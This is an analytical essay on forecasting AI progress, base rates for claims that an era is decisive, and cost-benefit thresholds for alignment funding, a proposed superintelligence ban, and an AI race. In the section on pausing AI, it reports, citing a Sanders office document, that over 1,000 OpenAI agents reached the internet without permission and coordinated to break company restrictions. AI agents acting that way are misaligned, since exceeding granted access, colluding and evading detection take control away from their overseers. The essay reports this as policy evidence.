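People who extended the trends in computing power and benchmark scores, as MacAskill's inside-view forecasters did, predicted the rise in time horizons. *AI 2027* also predicted that AI would speed up AI research. By METR's central estimate, this is happening sooner than in the scenario, but at the low end of METR's range, 1.3, it would be happening later.

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted a gap between tasks that a computer can check and tasks that need judgement, and every experiment that looked for this gap has found it. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) now expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, and emphasise the slowness of organisations. The historian of technology Lee Vinsel (2026), in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, told fellow historians in November that people were taking up generative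 AI in "the most normal way imaginable". Google DeepMind's October report also fits the sceptics' view better, since it shows AI writing most of the code with no clear effect on the pace.

deBoer's principle did not predict any of these results. It was a rule about where to start, and in 2024 he combined it with the judgement that AI was mainly good for mediocre student essays and fantasy football logos. That judgement has failed. His point about bias stands, but the Riemann proof is correct whatever Alpöge thinks about the importance of the age.

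Professional forecasters still give much later dates than the AI Futures Project. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming that this happens within the century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. They answered in April and May, before the autumn's results. The milestone is also much broader than replacing AI researchers, so someone could expect AI to replace AI researchers in 2027 but not reach this milestone until 2047, which would be consistent with Narayanan's account of slow and uneven progress.

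Kapoor's group plans to repeat its research experiments regularly with better models. If the AI Futures Project is right, scores of 1 and 2 out of 6 should rise to passing marks by the end of 2027.

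## What the record does to a probability and to a decision to act now

Those scores will take at least a year to arrive, and donors and governments are deciding what to do about AI now. Past claims that an era was decisive can help them, but only once the claims are sorted, because the people who made them were wrong in different directions.

### Errors in opposite directions

| Kind of claim | Examples | What happened |
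|---|---|---|
| A science is nearly finished | Diderot, Jolly, Michelson | Far more change came than they expected |
| A breakthrough is near | Simon, Minsky, Moravec | It came much later than they expected, or has not come yet |
| A breakthrough is far off | Rutherford on atomic power, superforecasters on the mathematics olympiad | It came much sooner than they expected |
| A disaster will come by a certain date | Russell, Snow, Ehrlich | It did not come |
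| A disaster will come if people carry on as they are | Molina and Rowland on CFCs | The damage began, and governments banned the cause |
| The present will shape the distant future | Li Si, Hamilton | Li Si was partly right, and Hamilton's claim is hard to score |

Claims that a field is nearly complete, like Michelson's about physics, differ from false alarms about change, like Minsky's about AI, though sceptics sometimes list both men among people who misjudged their own time. If the failure of completion claims bears on AI at all, it counts against anyone who says that AI has nearly reached its limits, since that is a completion claim too.

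No single correction would fix all these errors. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* quotes the computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider, who wrote in 1965 that people tend to overestimate what can happen in one year and underestimate what can happen in five or ten. The 2016 survey's forecast for sorting programs fits this pattern, because the predicted date was five years too late, but Simon's twenty-year forecast for machines that could do any human work does not.

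### How the base rate depends on the cases

Laplace's rule also works for a record with some successes in it. After a given number of cases, the chance that the next one is a hit is

(hits + 1) ÷ (cases + 2)

If someone lists 20 claims that an era was decisive and none of them came true, Laplace's rule of succession gives 1/22, or 4.5%. If one came true, it gives 2/22, or 9%. So the base rate doubles if Li Si counts as right, which depends on whether "decisive" means deciding the history of China or the fate of one dynasty.

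How the question is framed matters even more. Suppose the 20 were ten completion claims and ten imminence claims, and all of them failed. They score 0 out of 20 as claims about the speaker's own era. But if the question is how often change went beyond what the speaker expected, the ten completion claims count as hits, and the same 20 cases give a probability of 11/22, or 50%.

The cases are not independent either. Russell, Snow, Kahn and Morgenthau all worried about the same nuclear standoff, so its peaceful end made all four wrong. If 20 warnings concern only five separate dangers, the record is closer to 0 out of 5, and the rule gives 1/7, or 14%.

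Misquotations affect the estimated probability far less than forgotten cases could. Removing the sentence falsely attributed to Kelvin and Minsky's disputed "three to eight years" from a list of 20 failures raises the estimate only from 4.5% to 5%. Adding 20 forgotten failures to the remaining 18 would halve it to 2.5%, while adding two forgotten successes instead would raise it to nearly 14%.

Some warnings thatProved right have been forgotten, and collections of failed predictions rarely include them. Winston Churchill warned about German rearmament in the 1930s, and epidemiologists warned about pandemics for years before 2020. In 1924, Churchill also asked whether a bomb the size of an orange might have the force of "a thousand tons of cordite". *The Free World Must Prevail*, Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay in *Situational Awareness* about the race to build superintelligence, opens with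 that passage. The Hiroshima bomb was about fifteen times as powerful as Churchill suggested, though it weighed over four tonnes.

A count of correct warnings also can't include one of human extinction, since nobody would be left to record it. Warnings of disasters that leave survivors, such as Snow's about a bomb exploding and Ehrlich's about famines, are a better test, and both of those were wrong.

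A base rate between 2% and 15% therefore seems defensible for broad claims that an era is decisive, and any single figure depends on several choices.

### A belief that turns up in every era

Suppose that 5% of eras are decisive, and that in 90% of those, thoughtful people believe their era is decisive. How strongly this belief suggests that an era is decisive then depends on how common the belief is in ordinary eras. The table shows the results for 1,000 eras, of which 50 are decisive.

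| Ordinary eras with the belief | Decisive eras with it | Ordinary eras with it | Chance that an era with the belief is decisive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 45 | 855 | 45 in 900, or 5% |
| 60% | 45 | 570 | 45 in 615, or about 7% |
| 10% | 45 | 95 | 45 in 140, or about 32% |

If people believe their era is decisive just as often in ordinary eras as in decisive ones, the belief isn't evidence either way, and the probability stays at 5%. Sceptics who say "every generation thinks this" have removed one reason for believing the claim, but they often write as if they had refuted it.

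The probability would fall below 5% only if people believe their era is decisive less often in decisive eras than in ordinary ones. That could be true, since few farmers or weavers in 1740 can have thought that they were about to live through the biggest economic change since farming began. If people held the belief in 30% of decisive eras and 60% of ordinary ones, the probability would fall to 2.6%. The best evidence points the other way, however. The cables that American diplomats marked as important were about 42 times as likely as a random cable to enter the historical record.

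Nobody has measured how often people in ordinary eras believed their own era was decisive. In surveys, about a third of Americans expected the world to end in their lifetime. Using that share as the rate would give a posterior of 12%, but the surveys cover the general public at one time, and specialists may be harder or easier to alarm.

Combining this calculation with Laplace's rule can also count the same evidence twice. The 5% is a share of all eras, whether or not anyone thought them special, while the 1/22 from the list of 20 is a share of only those eras in which somebody made the claim. Anyone who starts from 1/22 has already counted the belief and shouldn't raise the figure because people hold it today.

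### Evidence from people who already believe

Moderately strong independent evidence, with a Bayes factor of 10, would change the probability much more than the belief itself does, and more than most of the disputes over the base rate do. Such evidence might be a measurement of how fast AI is improving, as long as someone who thought the present quite ordinary would have got the same result. The odds behind the 7% are 45 to 570, and multiplying them by 10 gives 450 to 570, or 44%. The same evidence would raise the 32% to 83%.

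But the people who collect the evidence usually hold the belief. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, noted in a reply to Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* that he was "raising millions of dollars for an investment fund" based on the same thesis. Lawfare was right to mention it, but readers still have to decide how much to discount his evidence.

One way is to estimate the chance *b* that the assessor would have reported strong evidence whatever they found. Suppose an honest assessor would see a warning sign 90% of the time in a decisive era and 9% of the time in an ordinary one, which gives the factor of 10. For a biased assessor the factor becomes

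(*b* + (1 − *b*) × 0.9) ÷ (*b* + (1 − *b*) × 0.09)

| Chance of a report whatever the facts | Bayes factor | From 7% | From 32% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 44% | 83% |
| 10% | 5.0 | 28% | 70% |
| 20% | 3.4 | 21% | 62% |
| 50% | 1.7 | 12% | 45% |

Even a small bias greatly weakens a report as evidence. A 10% chance that an interested party would make the report whether or not the claim is true halves the factor by which the report raises the odds of the claim. However large the bias, that factor never drops below 1, so the report is weak evidence for the claim and never evidence against it.

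The discount should depend on how easily other people can check the result. It should be close to zero for the Riemann proof, since Lean accepts or rejects a proof without regard to who submitted it. It should be larger for METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic, because outsiders can check much less of it, and larger still for an essay by someone raising a fund, at least for the parts that rest on the author's judgement.

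Warnings that go against the speaker's own interest deserve a smaller discount. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reported that current employees of AI companies had endorsed the ban. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, called "an existential catastrophe for humanity" the most likely outcome of the current path. A ban would probably cost them money. But they may have heard a great deal about the danger from like-minded colleagues, and the shared view of twenty colleagues who persuaded one another is closer to one piece of evidence than to twenty.

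### The probability at which acting pays

A probability alone doesn't settle whether to act, since people insure their houses against fires that will almost certainly never happen. Suppose an action costs *c*, and a loss *L* will occur with probability *p* if nobody acts. If the action prevents a fraction *e* of such losses, its expected benefit is *p* × *e* × *L*, so it pays when

*p* > *c* ÷ (*e* × *L*)

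If an action costs 1, is 20% effective and addresses a possible loss of 100, it is worth taking when the chance of loss is above 1 ÷ (0.2 × 100), or 5%. It returns 1.4 for every 1 spent if that chance is 7%, and 6.4 if it is 32%. Two people whose sharply different views of history lead them to these two estimates should therefore both act.

They would choose differently if the action cost 5, because the threshold would then be 25%. An action that cost 1 but worked only 2% of the time would need a probability of 50%. Past false alarms provide a good deal of evidence about *p* but very little about *c* or *e*, which can matter just as much.

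The *p* in this rule is also smaller than the chance that an era is decisive, because a decisive era may go well without anyone's help. If one decisive era in four would end in disaster without that help, a 32% chance of living in one means an 8% chance of the loss, which is still above the 5% threshold. A 7% chance of living in one would put the chance of the loss below 2%, and so below the threshold.

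The rule goes wrong when *L* becomes enormous. If the loss is the whole future of humanity, almost any action passes at almost any probability, including actions that contradict each other. People who use such numbers need to compare the actions and count the ways each could make things worse.

### Waiting to learn

Acting now can be better than never acting but worse than waiting to learn more. The same action costs 1 and prevents 20% of a loss of 100. Suppose a year of study would show for certain whether the danger was real. At a 7% chance of loss, acting now is worth 0.07 × 20 − 1, or 0.4. Someone who waits pays the cost only if the danger proves real, so waiting is worth 0.07 × (20 − 1), or about 1.3.

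Delay may make the action less effective, and the likelier the danger, the smaller the loss of effectiveness needed to make waiting a mistake. If the probability of danger is 7%, waiting is still the better choice as long as effectiveness stays above about 6.7%, so the delay could remove nearly two-thirds of it. If the probability is 32%, effectiveness has to stay at or above 17.9%, so waiting stops being the better choice once the delay has removed about a tenth of it.

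This gives too much weight to waiting, since no single year of study will settle whether AI is dangerous. If Ord is right that the uncertainty about dates will last, people who wait will learn little and lose time. But people can also learn from some preparations, and others keep a choice open with little money or effort.

Officials closed off that choice in the American swine flu campaign of 1976. After a soldier died of a new strain of influenza in February, the government decided to make a vaccine and give it to the whole population. More than 40 million people had received it by December, when officials stopped the campaign because some recipients had developed a rare paralysis. The pandemic never came. Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, who reviewed the affair for the next administration, criticised officials for deciding on manufacture and vaccination together. The government could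 have made the vaccine, stored it, and waited to see whether the virus spread.

### Alarm fatigue

An unnecessary alarm can also make people ignore the next one. In experiments described in *Cry Wolf* (1984), the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz warned volunteers that they would get an electric shock and then cancelled it. Their bodies reacted less strongly to the next warning.

Findings from outside the laboratory conflict. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter (2009) compared tornadoes across parts of the United States and found that expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher where the false alarm rate was one standard deviation higher. But Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter (1998) surveyed people on the Carolina coast after two hurricanes and found that an earlier unnecessary evacuation had little effect on whether people left the next time. JungKyu Rhys Lim and colleagues (2019) surveyed more than 4,000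 residents of the American south-east and found that a county's actual false alarm rate did not predict whether people took shelter.

The most useful result may come from Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn (2015), who had volunteers decide, night after night, whether to salt a town's roads on the advice of an imperfect computer program. Slightly reducing false alarms did not significantly affect whether people followed the advice. Also giving them the probability of frost made them follow it more often and make better decisions.

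People learn within an hour whether a tornado warning was right, but a warning about superintelligence, like the setting of the Doomsday Clock, may stay unresolved for decades. In the meantime, the public may judge the warnings by their tone, or by accompanying predictions whose dates have passed. People who warn about AI therefore have reason to give probabilities and ranges, and to avoid naming a single year unless the evidence supports it.

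Lost trust also raises the threshold for acting. If an action costs 1, and a false alarm does a further 1 unit of damage to trust, the action pays only when

20*p* > 1 + (1 − *p*)

which means a *p* above 9.5% instead of 5%. An action that people hardly notice, such as a research grant, does little damage of this kind. A ban that turned out to be unnecessary could do a lot.

### Funding alignment research

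Coefficient Giving, the grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy, committed $168 million to AI safety work in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026. In *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it gives two main reasons for moving quickly. Transformative AI may arrive within a few years, and money is worth more now than in two years because organisations need time to hire and plan. It recently granted $160 million to Resolution, a new alignment organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, and approved a separate $10 million grant 12 days after the first conversation.

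The history of missed dates does little to weaken the case for most of this programme. Its director writes that most of the work is worth doing "even under long timelines", and only one team plans specifically for AI arriving within the next few years. The argument about hiring would hold even if powerful AI were twenty years away. The record matters most for that team and for any grant that makes sense only if AI arrives very soon.

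The threshold is also low. Suppose $1 billion of research is meant to prevent a loss worth one year of the world's output, about $120 trillion. If the chance of the loss is 5%, the research pays for itself by preventing one in 6,000 such losses. If the chance is 0.5%, it has to prevent one in 600. The real threshold is higher, because donors can do more than a dollar's worth of good with a dollar elsewhere. If they can do ten dollars' worth, the research has to prevent one loss in 60 at a 0.5% chance of loss.

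The argument for acting now depends mainly on whether alignment research works, which the record of failed predictions can't show. Funding is also growing faster than anyone can check what earlier grants achieved. Coefficient Giving says it will keep refusing good proposals to concentrate on its most important bets, but a typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the investigator. Such quick decisions make sense if time is short but are otherwise wasteful.

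Governments have used similar language when committing much smaller sums. In July 2025, the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* announced a fund of over £15 million for alignment research. Irving, then the institute's chief scientist, called alignment "one of the most urgent and under-resourced challenges of our time". Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, went further, saying "We are at a hinge moment in the story of AI." The institute says the fund later grew to £27 million and that it chose 60 of the more than 800 applications it received.

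The large number of applicants is good evidence that researchers wanted more money than was available, but weaker evidence that the extra projects would have reduced the risk. The fund would be worth having even if Solomon's hinge claim were false, as long as alignment were an important problem with too few people working on it.

According to the British announcement, solving alignment would also remove "one of the largest barriers to AI adoption - trust". Success could therefore speed up the use of AI as well as make it safer. A donor who thinks the main danger is moving too fast should value alignment work somewhat less for that reason.

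### Pausing AI and banning superintelligence

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Their summary defines superintelligence as AI that can match or exceed human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would ban superintelligence permanently, with prison sentences of up to 20 years. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator has written safety rules.

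Sanders had told the Senate in February that this was the beginning of "the most profound technological revolution in world history" (Congressional Record, 2026). His case for the bill relies more on recent incidents than on that claim. His office's *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* describes more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI that reached the internet without permission and coordinated to break the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover this, according to the same document. It also notes that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had each promised to halt or delay development if their technology advanced faster than their safeguards.

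Incidents like these are the kind of independent evidence that can outweigh a low base rate, with some discount because campaigners chose them. They show that companies can temporarily lose control of present-day systems, but not that a pause next year would come too late, which is the premise with the weakest historical support. For example, governments still limited nuclear testing and missiles after the Franck Report's deadline had passed. A machine that could improve itself might leave no such second chance, but that argument depends on how AI works, and the historical record can neither establish nor refute it.

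President Donald Trump has used the record of past predictions to argue against warnings about AI. At the United Nations in September, he said that "the very same people" who had predicted that global warming would kill everyone in 12 years now say the same about AI, according to AFP's *Trump renames artificial intelligence as 'super intelligence', rejects international regulation of AI* (2026).

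His example is another distorted quotation. In 2018 the UN's climate panel reported that limiting warming to 1.5 °C would require carbon dioxide emissions to fall by about 45% by 2030. Headlines reported this as "12 years" to prevent catastrophe, and some campaigners then said the world would end in 12 years. The panel had not predicted that anyone would be dead by 2030, and that year has not arrived. Even if the panel had made such a forecast and it had failed, the failure would count against AI researchers only to the extent that they were the same people or reasoned in the same way.

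A pause requires giving up much more than research does, so it takes a higher probability to justify. The next table uses invented numbers, with a loss of 100 in every row, to show where the disagreement lies.

| Action | Cost | Effectiveness | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | 1 | 20% | 5% |
| A pause that other countries join | 5 | 50% | 10% |
| A pause by one country alone | 5 | 10% | 50% |

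At a 7% chance of loss, only the research is worthwhile. At 32%, a joint pause is also worthwhile, but a unilateral one still isn't. Whether China joins may therefore matter more than the choice of reference class. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports Casar saying that some people, including some in the industry, objected to a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. The bill would direct the government to seek an agreement, but the pause would take effect whether or not one had been reached.

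The losses from a ban include whatever AI would have achieved in the meantime. ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank, named faster medical breakthroughs, scientific research and higher productivity. These losses are real, and some sick people can't wait. They are much larger if the law also stops AI that is already useful. The bill would ban any system with a "precursor" trait that "could lead to" superintelligence, including the capacity to automate AI research. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that the sponsors had said today's models can do this. On that reading, the bill would ban the leading models at once.

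The permanent ban also assumes that nobody will ever learn to build superintelligence safely. That is close to a completion claim about alignment, and completion claims have a bad record. Congress could repeal the law later, but supporters of repeal would have to win the argument again after a whole agency had been built around the prohibition. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, opposes the bill for a related reason in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026). He could accept a temporary pause, even one lasting years, until people have better ideas about regulation and alignment.

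A temporary pause is easier to defend because it is a way of waiting to learn more. In March, Sanders had already introduced a narrower bill (U.S. Senate, 2026) that would stop construction of new data centres until Congress passed a law to protect the public from AI. The companies' old promises to pause depended on what the models could do, so they also avoided naming a date. Like Molina and Rowland's warning, such a promise can be right whether powerful AI comes in 2027 or 2057.

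### Racing to build it first

Supporters of a race also say that the next few years are decisive, but conclude that their own side should go faster. *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), published by the White House, says the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI, and that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. Roll Call reported that Trump said at the United Nations, "whoever wins superintelligence wins." Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence will give "a decisive economic and military advantage" and that the survival of the free world will be at stake.

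This argument needs more premises than the case for research or the case for a pause:

- Superintelligence is near enough for a race today to affect who gets it.
- The first country to build it gains a lead that others cannot close.
- That country can control what it has built.
- Racing does not make a disaster much more likely.

Anyone who discounts warnings about AI because past predictions failed should discount hopeful claims that a decisive change is near just as heavily, because hope doesn't make such claims more reliable. Trump didn't do this in his speech. He dismissed the people who say superintelligence is dangerous by pointing to earlier false alarms, and then predicted that superintelligence would decide which country wins.

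History is fairly strong evidence against the second premise. The American monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted four years. The Action Plan says the United States must win the AI race "just like we won the space race", but winning that race gave Americans no lasting control over space or over anyone else. Li Si's case is the best precedent for a decisive victory, since Qin conquered its rivals for good, but its dynasty fell after fifteen years. AI that rapidly improved itself could break this pattern, because a lead of months might then grow instead of shrinking. That would require something like Good's intelligence explosion, for which there is still little evidence.

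Countries have also been bad at judging their rivals' progress. American and British scientists built the atomic bomb partly because they feared that Germany would get there first, but in late 1944 an Allied mission found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project, but the work continued. In the late 1950s many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. By September 1961, after satellites had photographed the launch sites, American intelligence put the number of Soviet launchers at 10 to 25, and the United States was ahead. American intelligence had earlier made the opposite mistake, expecting the first Soviet atomic bomb later than it came. So a government's claim that its rival is close behind may be right, but it is not very strong evidence.

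The case for racing assumes that the country that builds superintelligence first can control it, which requires solving alignment. If nobody can control it, winning the race leads to an accident. Even someone who accepts the whole case for racing therefore has a strong reason to fund alignment research.

Whether a race makes sense depends on how much danger it adds. Suppose that a hostile rival getting superintelligence first would be a loss of 50, and losing control of AI would be a loss of 100. If racing cuts the chance of the first from 30% to 10%, it reduces the expected loss by 0.2 × 50, or 10. If the haste also raises the chance of losing control from 10% to 25%, it adds an expected loss of 15, and the race is a mistake. If it raises that chance by only 5 percentage points, it adds an expected loss of 5, and the race makes sense. These figures are made up too, and nobody has good ones.

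A large lead weakens the argument further. Trump told the United Nations that the United States was ahead of China "by a lot". If he is right, the United States could use some of that lead to test its models more carefully and still finish first.
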